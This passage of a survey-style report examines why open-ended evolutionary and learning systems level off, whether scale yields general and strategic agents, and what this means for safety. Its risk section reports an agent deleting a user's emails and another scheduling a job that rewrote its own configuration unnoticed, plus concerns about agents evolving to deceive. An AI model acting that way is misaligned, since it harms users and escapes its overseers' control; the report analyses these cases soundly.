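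Some comparisons with people test a different skill. In a study by Faldor and colleagues, 50 participants judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their judgements matched the automatic check 72.7 per cent of the time. In the study of coding agents, the language model and a person labelled 200 edits by type, and their labels matched exactly for 74.5 per cent of the edits. *TerraLingua* mentions a comparison between its judge and human assessments but reports no figures.

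The earlier comparison between GPT-5 and three trained annotators does concern novelty, but agreement with people is an imperfect standard for an open-ended system. AlphaZero's style eventually became too strange for an average player to learn from, so a judge that always agreed with such players might have dismissed some of its best ideas.

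## Why the systems level off

The systems described so far suggest six explanations for why a system levels off. The curve looks much the same in each case, so researchers can tell the explanations apart only by changing the system or measuring something else.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The environment has run out of new problems | New kinds of problem restart the curve, and a larger agent doesn't |
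| The agent or genome is too small | A larger one restarts the curve on the same problems |
| Selection has settled or is cycling | Change stops, or it continues while novelty stops |
| The curriculum has lost its signal | The same agent improves on the same tasks when a different rule chooses them |
| The run was too short | The curve rises again with more time and no other change |
| The measure misses the novelty that remains | Another measure of the same run is still rising |

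In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared after a long wait without anyone changing the program, so a short run can mislead. In Avida, a count of rewarded functions stops at nine while fitness can still rise, so the choice of measure matters. The agents that Beukman and colleagues trained had stalled because of their curriculum, and they started learning again under a different rule for choosing tasks.

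Dolson and colleagues saw both settling and cycling when they tested the MODES measures on populations of 20-bit strings. A fixed table determined each string's fitness. In ordinary runs, change fell almost to zero. When they switched between two tables every 500 generations, change jumped at each switch and soon fell back. In other runs, a string lost fitness if it resembled the rest of the population. This kept change going but did not significantly raise novelty by the end, so the population was probably cycling through genotypes it had already found.

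A short run is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a sceptic can always ask for a longer one.

### What happened when researchers raised a limit

The table below lists the experiments that raised a limit. All of them appear earlier in this report except the one that lengthened the bit strings.

| System | Limit raised | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit strings | Genome, from 20 to 100 bits | Informative sites | Rose past 20, then stopped at 100 |
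| Geb | Neurons only | Active genes in the most complex agent | Approached a ceiling |
| Geb | World size only | Same | Approached a ceiling |
| Geb | Both together | Same | Grew with the logarithm of scale |
| Avida | Rewarded functions, from none to nine | Informative sites | Still rising at the end instead of levelling off |
| Avida | Same | New genotypes | Slow decline in both cases |
| POET | Terrain encoding, from five numbers to a network | Courses created and solved | Still rising at 60,000 iterations instead of flattening at about 20,000 |
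| POET | Walker's network, from two layers of 20 units to two of 40 | Same | More courses, but slower growth after about 13,000 iterations |
| AdA | Network, from 6 to 265 million parameters | Scores on held-out tasks | Higher |
| AdA | Task pool, from 200 million to 25 billion | Same | Higher, and more so for the larger network |

These results may mean that a system runs into one limit at a time, and that removing it exposes the next. Geb fits this well, since raising either limit alone soon stopped helping. AdA partly fits, because a larger network stopped helping much sooner in a single room than across 4,000 worlds.

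POET seems to fit this pattern as well. Richer terrain removed the first plateau, and the walkers' networks then looked like the next obstacle. But two teams ran those experiments, which makes them harder to compare. The second team's best walkers also often had the smaller networks, so having too few units can't be the whole explanation.

AdA's task pool is a clearer exception. The smaller network improved with more tasks, and larger networks improved without more tasks. If only one limit had mattered at a time, raising the other should have done nothing. The limits in AdA seem to be gradual, with the number of tasks and the size of the network both always holding the agent back to some degree.

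Some systems got past a plateau without anyone raising a limit. AdA and the agents in Fork-and-Flush needed only a fresh start to improve again. In both cases the agent's own history was holding it back, a cause missing from the usual explanations. This cause most resembles selection settling, except that it happens within one learner.

In Tierra, removing the disadvantage of being long made Standish's programs longer but no more complex. This does not settle whether the one-limit-at-a-time account is right, because some other limit may have been in force, and the same could be said of any intervention that fails. The account is only worth testing if someone names the next limit in advance and then raises both limits, as Channon did with Geb.

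### Four proposed conditions

An alternative to removing limits one by one is to ask what a system needs in order to avoid them. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria*, proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
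3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Individuals must meet the criterion to reproduce, which keeps the population from degenerating into trivial behaviour. On Earth, an organism must build and maintain a working reproductive system. The first individual must already meet the criterion, or nothing could reproduce. Most evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, start from random individuals.

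The second condition is included because no designer could write an endless series of tasks, so evolution has to create new ones itself, as when the arrival of trees made giraffes possible. The argument for the third is similar. If individuals didn't choose where to act, the program would have to choose for them, and it would need to recognise opportunities that didn't exist when it was written.

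Fitness is not on the list. Soros and Stanley argue that ranking individuals against one another can eliminate those whose descendants would have been interesting, and nobody can identify them in advance. They see fitness in nature as a by-product of the minimal criterion.

The conditions are proposed only as necessary, and may not be sufficient. They imply that a world whose members don't interact should stall, which fits Avida without parasites. The third condition also implies that POET can't be open-ended, because the program decides which course each walker trains on. But POET with the richer terrain was still solving new courses when its runs ended, so it may be a counterexample, though a longer run might show a plateau.

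### Removing the conditions in Chromaria

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test the list. The world is mostly white with a colourful border, and its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre. A neural network receives the colours near each creature and guides its movement. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself, which succeeds if the colours at that spot are close enough to its own.

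Creatures that plant successfully join a queue of up to 100 parents and reproduce in turn, so they don't compete directly. Their bodies stay in the world permanently, so a creature with a new colour gives later creatures a new place to plant. This is how Chromaria meets the second condition.

To remove that condition, they prevented the creatures from sensing one another, so that only the original border and background could provide a match. They ran each version ten times, five in each of two colour schemes, for 50,000 reproductions. The population spread across the world and diversified in every standard run but in none of the control runs. Under one colour scheme, the variance of the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the standard runs and 380 in the controls. Under the other, it was 1,579 and 625.

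Some of this difference follows from the design, because creatures that can match only the original scenery have fewer places to go and their paths are bound to vary less. The variance sums up a whole run in one number, so it can't show whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end. The experiment shows that Chromaria's expansion depends on its creatures making room for one another, but it doesn't show that the expansion would continue.

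*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) later tested the first condition with runs seven times as long. It varied how closely a creature had to match its surroundings.

| Match required | Runs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 87.5% (the usual setting) | 20 |
| 75% | 10 |
| None, so every creature reproduces | 10 |

They report that evolution stagnated both when the criterion was extremely strict and when they removed it altogether. A criterion that was too strict made the population converge, and one that was too loose let the world degrade into chaos. Between these extremes, the population diversified in an orderly way. A system that has a criterion might therefore still level off because its designer set the threshold badly. In most artificial worlds the criterion is implicit, so the designer may not know there is a threshold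 to adjust.

*Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) extended these tests. According to Dolson and colleagues, the experiments removed each of the first three conditions and counted new species, which Soros identified by their colouring. The results were strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three for change and novelty. The best evidence for the fourth condition comes from other systems, such as the bit strings that could never have more than 20 informative sites until someone lengthened them.

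This evidence covers only Chromaria, and a condition that is essential there could be unnecessary in a world built differently. Nobody has shown that meeting all four conditions is enough to prevent a plateau, even in Chromaria.

### The case for ecology

Biologists would call the second condition ecology. A new species is a new source of food, shelter or danger for others, and species that evolve to exploit it create further opportunities. *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems* (Dolson, 2019) argues that such feedback loops promote diversification in both nature and software.

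Lenski's *E. coli* experiment shows that ecology can arise without anyone designing it. Each of the 12 populations started from a single ancestor, yet Dolson and colleagues report that several now contain types whose success depends on how common they are. In one case, the types specialise in different resources, and some live on what others release.

Dolson also created ecology in Avida by restricting rewards to particular places. In one experiment, programs earned a reward for performing NOT in one circular patch and OR-NOT in another, each with a radius of 14 cells. When the centres of the patches were 14 cells apart, three kinds of program coexisted. When the centres were 30 cells apart, the patches no longer touched and no program could do both. In related experiments, diversity was highest at intermediate distances, where the reward areas partly overlapped.

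Dolson concludes that uneven resources increase evolutionary potential as well as diversity. The thesis assesses this potential by whether populations evolved EQU, a function on the experimenters' list. The result therefore shows that ecology can help a population reach the end of the list, but not that it can take the population further. Avida's parasites are more promising because they can change what a function is worth to the hosts.

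Keeping a population diverse evidently isn't enough to give it new things to do. Penalising similar bit strings, a standard way to imitate competition for resources, raised diversity but not novelty, and Dolson and colleagues found that the extra diversity reduced complexity. The strings couldn't create new opportunities for one another because the fixed table still determined what counted as a good string.

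### The case for major transitions

A major transition, in which individuals join to form a larger one, might remove several limits at once. The new individual starts with parts that already work, has room for more genes, and can interact with the world in ways its members couldn't. Channon suspects that transitions may be what Geb lacks.

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) accepts that evolution by natural selection needs variation, heredity and selection, but argues that these three produce only a limited kind of evolution. According to the paper, an endless stream of creative solutions would also require fission, fusion and cooperation. It tests all six conditions by applying them to the major transitions in life and culture.

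That is a reasonable first check, but a weak test of necessity. The known transitions are few and all successes, so almost any feature they share could look essential. An experiment like the one in Chromaria would be more convincing. Researchers could run the same world with and without fusion and see whether only the version without it levels off.

It is also uncertain whether the lack of transitions causes the plateau or results from it. Dolson and colleagues place transitions at the top of their hierarchy of properties, because the individuals that merge are typically already complex and diverse. If they are right, a system that levels off early may never produce such individuals, and so may never undergo a transition. Even if it did, Ackley's objection about finite worlds would still apply.

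### Trivial open-endedness

It is easy to build a system that never levels off. A program that prints every string in order becomes ever more complex if complexity means the length of the shortest description. We could call this trivial open-endedness, since the program meets the formal test without doing anything interesting. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, by Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, shows that any system that produces infinitely many different states counts as open-ended under measures of this kind.

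They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity must still keep reaching new highs, but any drops must also grow more slowly than complexity itself. They also use measures that give low scores to random strings.

One of these measures, *sophistication*, splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures the object's regularities and data that fill in the rest, and measures only the program's length. A record of a million coin tosses needs a lot of data but almost no program, so its sophistication is close to zero. By this measure, the counting system no longer passes, because it keeps returning to strings with little structure.

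### The link to undecidability

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that strong open-endedness requires undecidability, under these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and its rules and starting state have a finite description.
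- It has infinitely many possible states and never repeats one.
- A state is *adapted* if a short program can work out the relevant facts about the environment from it. For example, the state might be an organism's genome, and the program might use it to find the coordinates of food.
- The system is adapted at infinitely many times, written δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on.

A state M is adapted to an environment E if K(E | M) ≤ ε, where K(E | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces E when given M, and ε is a fixed limit.

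The theorem is that if complexity shows strong open-ended growth across the adapted states, no program can compute the time δᵢ from the number i.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose such a program exists. We could give it the number i, run the system until time δᵢ and obtain the i-th adapted state. We could then describe every adapted state with just its number i and a program that is the same for all of them.

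Most large numbers have no pattern, so for infinitely many states, the state's number i is random data. All the structure in those states must come from the fixed program. Their sophistication therefore stays below the length of that program plus a term that grows like log log i. With base-2 logarithms, log log i is only about 4.3 for the millionth state and reaches 10 when i has about 300 digits. Complexity would keep falling back to almost the same level, which strong open-endedness rules out.

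The same argument applies to any infinite subset of the adaptation times, so a program could identify only finitely many of them.

A system could run another program one step at a time and become adapted only when that program stops. Anyone who could always predict when such systems adapt could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The theorem also implies that the complete run of a deterministic, computable system can't be strongly open-ended, because a program can easily list every time step (1, 2, 3 and so on). Strong growth could occur only across a selection of time steps that no program can pick out.

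Hernández-Orozco and colleagues don't show that any computable system achieves even this. Their one example adapts a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve to produce ever larger numbers. Running it would require solving the halting problem at every step, to determine which mutated programs eventually stop. The theorem establishes what a strongly open-ended system would have to be like without showing that one can be built.

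### What this means for a real computer

A real computer doesn't meet the assumption of infinitely many states. With n bits of memory it has at most 2ⁿ states, so a deterministic program must eventually repeat one, and from then on it cycles. Ordinary random-number generators don't prevent this, because they are deterministic programs too. Someone with enough time could answer any question about the program by running it until it repeats a state.

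A system with finite memory can't produce new states forever, but no experiment runs long enough to exhaust them. Just 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finite memory therefore can't explain why POET's first version leveled off after 20,000 iterations.

Undecidability doesn't explain why the systems level off either. The theorem concerns what happens in the limit, and a program could store the adaptation times from any finite run as a list, so no experiment can confirm or refute it. The theorem resembles Soros and Stanley's argument that no designer could write an endless progression of tasks in advance, but their argument is a practical claim about designers and doesn't depend on the theorem.

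López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart in finite systems. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, they simulated networks of 100 nodes that switch on and off according to rules. An ordinary network has fixed rules and soon settles into a single repeating cycle. They compared it with networks that had additional mechanisms loosely inspired by undecidability, such as rules that contradict themselves or random switches between sets of rules. Their score is high when a network keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles and approaches zero when it stays in one.

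The benefit of random switching depended heavily on the rest of the system. Random switching scored best with regular updates and few connections, but its score fell almost to zero when updates came at random times and some nodes had many more connections than others.

These mechanisms are undecidable only by analogy, because a network of 100 nodes has a finite number of states. The score also rises when a network returns to the same few cycles, which would count as change without novelty under the MODES measures. López-Díaz and colleagues describe the score as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness and acknowledge that, with a fixed set of nodes, it can't capture the appearance of a new kind of variable.

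### Is biology itself unbounded?

In most of these explanations, the biosphere is proof that a system can avoid levelling off. Although it is finite, López-Díaz and colleagues call it "effectively open-ended", meaning it shows no clear sign of running out of new forms.

Biologists disagree about whether diversity has a limit. Dolson and colleagues cite Harmon and Harrison, who argued in 2015 that the number of species is unbounded even across whole continents. In the same issue of *The American Naturalist*, Rabosky and Hurlbert argued that ecological limits largely determine the number of species. In their view, once a continent fills up, new species mostly replace old ones. That would look like bounded diversity with positive new activity, which artificial systems achieve quite often.

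The dispute about complexity is mainly over its cause. Dolson and colleagues write that complexity in the biosphere appears to be growing without bound, but they note that the mechanism is debated. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms could become more complex even if evolution didn't favour complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently. If lineages then drift at random, they can move far only towards greater complexity.

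Suppose a lineage, like the coin-tossing walker, gains or loses one unit of complexity at each step with equal chance, but can't go below the minimum. On average it will be about 8 units above the minimum after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Its complexity has no upper limit, even though nothing pushes it upwards.

If selection favoured complexity everywhere, the simplest organisms should have become more complex too, whereas if complexity only drifts, some should have stayed near the minimum. Bacteria are still simple and extremely numerous, which fits drift for life as a whole but doesn't exclude selection for complexity in particular groups, such as predators and prey in an arms race.

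If Gould was right, complexity needs only variation, time and room to expand in order to grow, so an artificial system with enough of all three should eventually become more complex. In Standish's run of Tierra, programs had room to grow but complexity didn't increase. We can't tell from one run whether Tierra lacked something essential or just needed more time.

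## Whether greater scale gives more general and more strategic agents

If Tierra needed only more running time, a bigger computer would eventually provide it. Some researchers hope greater scale will do much more and produce agents that can do almost anything.

A testable version of that hope is that agents keep scoring higher on unfamiliar tasks, and keep behaving more strategically, as computation, the variety of environments and the size of the agents increase. Strategic behaviour here means planning that takes account of how others will respond. Both gains must come without new design work by people, because researchers can often restart progress in a stalled system by building it a new world, and such progress is little evidence about the effect of scale.

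### The case for scale

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gave the most ambitious early version of the argument. Jeff Clune, who helped build POET, describes two routes to general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. On the manual route, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one, then work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. On the other route, an AI-generating algorithm would learn the network's design, learning method and training environments.

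Clune's evidence is partly historical. Until about 2012, computer-vision researchers hand-picked the features a program should look for, such as edges and textures. Networks that learned their own features then overtook those programs, and much the same happened with speech and translation. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in learning systems themselves too, helped by its ability to use whatever computing power becomes available. He also points out that evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind.

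Evolution shows that an open-ended process can produce general and strategic agents, but it ran across a whole planet for about four billion years. Clune is betting that researchers can find shortcuts that cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude.

Clune doesn't think that enlarging today's systems would be enough. He argues that no amount of self-play at Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the world around the players never changes. He wants an encoding that could express every possible learning environment. Even with that encoding, people would still have the large task of designing a reward for choosing which environments to generate. Clune calls the right reward a wide-open question. His best suggestion is to favour environments that experienced agents learn faster than beginners do, but in which they still have something to learn.

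In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of making artificial data. Data from the agent's own experience doesn't have this problem, they argue, because a stronger agent gets into harder situations. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

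They also object to rewards based on human opinion. If experts score a plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn a better plan that the experts underrate. Rewards based on results, such as a student's exam marks or a material's measured strength, don't have this limit.

Silver and Sutton come closest to the scaling claim when they suggest that a single reward, pursued well enough, may produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal in a complex world demands many skills. The result then depends on how complex the world is. Hide-and-seek had a simple goal and produced six phases of strategy. Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in simulation, such as AlphaZero, never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones. They expect real-world experience to make that possible, so they argue more for a new source of experience than for larger simulations.

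### From necessary to sufficient

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Such an AI can by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People and societies accumulate knowledge by continually inventing things, so an AI that surpasses them must be able to keep inventing things too.

This argument is persuasive about the ability to discover, but Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also requires artifacts that the observer can learn from. If a system kept making correct discoveries that no human could follow, they accept that it would no longer be open-ended for human observers, yet it would hardly have stopped being superhuman. A superhuman system therefore need not be open-ended for humans, though we should want it to be.

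The process that creates the system needn't be open-ended either. Clune imagines an AI-generating algorithm whose only goal is to produce a machine that passes the Turing test, which requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. The algorithm would produce general AI and then halt.

Even if open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, scaling an open-ended method wouldn't necessarily produce it. Clune gives the example of an algorithm that generates musical innovations forever and never produces general AI. We would also have to assume that the system's novelty spreads to every kind of task, and that more computation makes it spread.

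Hughes and colleagues treat open-endedness and foundation models as separate dimensions and argue for combining them. They say that AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended even with ten times the computation. They don't claim that greater scale gives more general and more strategic agents, and anyone who cites their paper in favour of simply enlarging present systems is misreading it.

### The case against

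The scaling claim needs several properties to rise together, and in the systems covered so far they often come apart.

| System | What rose | What didn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra (Standish's run) | Program length | Complexity |
| POET | Number of courses solved | One walker's ability to cross most of them |
| Hide-and-seek | Number of strategies | Better building on new tasks |
| KataGo | Strength in ordinary play | Defence against an unfamiliar attack |
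| AdA | Scores on unfamiliar tasks | Planned exploration |

A measure that rises with scale may rise too slowly to matter. In Geb, for example, complexity grew only logarithmically. Such growth would still satisfy the claim as worded, because it never stops.

People have also kept supplying new kinds of environment. POET's designers replaced the five numbers that defined each environment with a neural network, and later researchers had a language model write the environments. DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand, then moved on to commercial video games and generated worlds. Any trend across these systems would therefore reflect the researchers' ingenuity as well as scale.

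Clune could fairly reply that each change handed more of the design to a machine, which is the trend he predicted. But people still decided each time when the old world was used up and what should replace it.

### More environments for language-model agents

The best recent evidence on environments comes from language models that use software tools. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple ran an experiment similar to Bauer and colleagues' comparison of one room with 4,000 worlds. They had a language model write 458,752 tasks with automatic checks and 64 simulated apps, each with its own database, with a median of 144 tools per app. They then trained 849 models of four sizes on different mixtures and tested them on apps the models hadn't seen.

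The best number of apps to draw training tasks from depended on how many tasks there were. For a 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps worked better than 64 when there were 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly better from 4,096 tasks upwards. The models trained on 8 apps levelled off at a lower level, even though the median app still had about half its tools unused at 1,024 tasks per app.

Szot and colleagues summarised the results in one formula:

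score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per task, D the number of batches of data in each database (most of it irrelevant to the task), and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As T grows, the second factor approaches 1, so adding more tasks can't raise the product above the first factor.

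The table shows how the ceiling behaves with the invented constants c₀ = −3 and c₁ = 0.5.

| Apps | Databases per task | Batches of data | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 4 | 4 | 0.97 |

Having eight times as many apps adds 0.35 at the top of the table and 0.09 at the bottom.

To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less computation, then predicted the results of the quarter of runs that used the most. Some of those used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The average error was about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks.

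This strongly supports part of the scaling claim, because more variety predictably raised scores on unfamiliar apps. But a score of 1 stands for the best results any of the 849 models achieved, and the formula can't exceed 1. Like the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted, the formula levels off by construction, so it can't show whether generality would keep rising. It also treats doubling the amount of irrelevant data as equivalent to doubling the number of apps, so a higher ceiling needn't mean more kinds of problem.

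The system also wasn't open-ended, because people chose the eight categories of app, such as shopping and finance, and the tasks didn't adapt to the learner. The models learned by copying a stronger model's successful attempts rather than by trial and error.

Two other studies did use reinforcement learning. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. About half of that improvement seems to come from one web-search test, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models of three sizes improved steadily as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the returns as diminishing because the first increase helped more than the second, but the first added 25 environments and the second only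 10.

### How much came from human data

A rival explanation is that the recent rise in general ability came mainly from human data, followed by training on tasks that people designed. Supporters of open-endedness accept much of this. Hughes and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to training on internet-scale data, and Silver and Sutton say that human data gave agents a breadth that simulation never gave them.

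The Apple experiment gives a rough idea of what each ingredient adds. The table compares the models before and after Szot and colleagues trained them on the full set of synthetic tasks. All three tests use tools and tasks outside the training set.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 27B, before | 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (harder set) | 14.7% | 66.4% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% | 74.2% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
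| BFCL | 27.3% | 51.1% | 54.4% | 65.0% |

The designed tasks helped the small model far more than the large one. But on two of the three tests, the large model did better before this training than the small model did after it, so on those tests, size and earlier training mattered more than the nearly half a million new tasks.

These columns don't cleanly separate human data from designed tasks, because the models had probably been trained on some designed tasks before Apple got them, and the stronger model they copied had also learned from human text. The kind of task also matters. When Szot and colleagues trained the same starting models on an older collection of 335,000 simulated tool-use conversations, scores fell in five of eight comparisons.

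Synthetic problems can be better than human-written ones for training a model with reinforcement learning. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds, including the deduction, abduction and induction tasks used in *Absolute Zero*. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, and solved more programming problems when given ten tries at each. However, the two sets differed in variety as well as source, and the model had already learned to read and program from human text.

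The ingredients probably multiply each other's effects. Human data supplies the breadth, practice makes it reliable, and trial and error against an exact checker can go beyond what any person has written, as the proofs of 2026 did. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed. But this account weakens the scaling claim, because no system described so far has reached such breadth without human data.

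### What a plateau means for risk

In some arguments about dangerous AI, strategic agents emerge from long competition in simulated worlds. The evidence that this would happen is modest, since hide-and-seek and self-play produced clever behaviour that transferred poorly. This is not very reassuring, because a plateau in one training method does not limit agents that people build in other ways.

Hughes and colleagues list Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, among the games in which programs have reached human-level play. The Diplomacy program combined a language model with strategic reasoning. To build such an agent, a developer can start from a model trained on centuries of writing about bargaining and bluffing, then add planning or self-play. Whether POET levels off has no bearing on how strategic the agent might become, and a strategic language model is not evidence that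 open-ended systems scale.

Clune worried that researchers working on AI-generating algorithms might combine the last missing ingredients without realising it, so that ability jumps after a long period in which little seemed to happen. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs. Box surfing in hide-and-seek, which emerged only after a long wait, was a harmless example of such a jump.

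He also worried about the agents' values. If a simulated world rewards ruthless competition, it may produce agents that deceive because deception wins there. Some developers might build such worlds anyway if they thought it was the fastest route.

### Whether safety has to come first

In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They derive a safety problem from the definition of novelty. If an observer stops learning at time t, the system will always produce a less predictable artifact later. A safety check made at time t therefore gradually loses its value.

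They write the risk of a future artifact A as R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], where h(A) is the harm A does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. An artifact is acceptable if R_t(A) ≤ ε. The check fails to carry over if one future artifact meets this limit and a later one doesn't.

The formula leaves out the most worrying case, an artifact that looks safe at time t and turns out not to be. Both risks use M_t, so they cover only later artifacts that the observer at time t already expects to be too dangerous.

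Novelty doesn't imply harm either, since the random walk from earlier is novel forever but harmless. The other half of the definition, learnability, helps overseers. In the simplest example, where the loss is T − t, an inspector who stopped at artifact 100 has a loss of 900 on artifact 1,000, while one who kept studying through artifact 999 has a loss of 1. The argument is therefore a strong case against one-off safety checks, but it doesn't show that oversight is impossible.

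A system could still produce artifacts faster than its overseers can understand them. If it produces 1,000 a week and people need a week to understand one, they fall 999 further behind every week. Sheth and colleagues say speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximised at once. They illustrate this trade-off more than they prove it, but it's plausible wherever checking depends on people.

Their real-world examples involve OpenClaw, a software agent. One such agent deleted a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that rewrote the agent's own configuration, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The second case fits the argument better, because the agent kept changing itself after any earlier check. The first was a memory failure, which could also happen to an agent that never did anything new.

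Sheth and colleagues recommend continual testing, monitors that evolve with the system, and limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last. Such limits would give overseers time to learn, but would somewhat reduce the novelty that people wanted from the system.

Sheth and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that groups of agents may settle into cooperation by themselves. They reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last. They agree that open-ended search can make other models safer by finding their weaknesses, but say that the search itself still needs safeguards. Another objection is that safety rules may be unenforceable or may hold up valuable science. They respond that they don't want to restrict development broadly, but this is in tension with their position that the risks must be addressed "before further development". The claim is easier to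 defend as a condition on deployment, as in their title.

Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. Their position is compatible with setting a condition on deployment, but not with finishing the safety work before doing the open-endedness research.

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic. They argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and that developers could gradually correct a bad reward. They add that physical experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement. These are real advantages, but noticing distress helps only if the agent's reward makes it respond, and the delay doesn't apply to work done entirely in software. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act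 alone for long periods.

### A test that could settle the scaling claim

Researchers could test whether greater scale gives more general and more strategic agents by fixing a system's design and changing only its scale. They would run it at five scales, each with ten times the computation of the last, and repeat every run. They would enlarge the agent and the range of environments separately and then together, as Channon did with Geb. The test would end if anyone changed the code or the world generator.

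The final test should use worlds that outsiders write after training ends. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026; not the OMNI team) suggests a way to ensure that these worlds are new. It defines an environment by its rules: which actions are possible, what those actions do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A new goal under the same rules is only a new task. Two worlds count as different only if some way of acting in them produces different observations or feedback, so changing an object's colour in the code wouldn't qualify if the agent can't see the change.

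Zhang and colleagues also propose scoring an agent after it has had a fixed number of steps, K, to adapt to each new world. They measure how much its score shifts between worlds by averaging the absolute differences. If an agent scores 70 in its home world and 90 and 50 in two new ones, the ordinary differences cancel out, but the average absolute difference is 20. However, this measure penalises the 90 as much as the 50. To test generality, it would be better to report the average and 10th-percentile scores, as Stooke and colleagues did in XLand.

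Strategy needs to be tested separately from generality. A test could use pairs of games that differ only in what the opponent can do. For example, in one version of hide-and-seek, the hiders learn at the start that seekers can climb ramps, and in the other they learn that seekers can't. A hider that plans around its opponents should lock the ramps before any seeker has moved, but only in the first version, while a hider acting from habit would lock them in both.

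Each scale would also need four versions of the system, to separate the effect of human data from the effect of an open-ended curriculum.

| Starting point | Fixed tasks written by people | Tasks the system generates |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | baseline | scaling claim in its pure form |
| Language model | human-data account | the combination Hughes and colleagues favour |

If generated tasks raised scores on both exams at every scale, with no sign of levelling off even when training started from a random network, the scaling claim would be well supported. If scores rose only for the versions that started as language models, the gains would depend mostly on human data. If agents became more general but the hiders kept locking harmless ramps, the claim that scale makes agents more strategic would have failed.

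Five scales can't show what happens at a sixth, but they cover a 10,000-fold range of computation, far more than the 16-fold extrapolation in the Apple study. Researchers could keep the experiment manageable by making the largest run the size of AdA's and the other four smaller.
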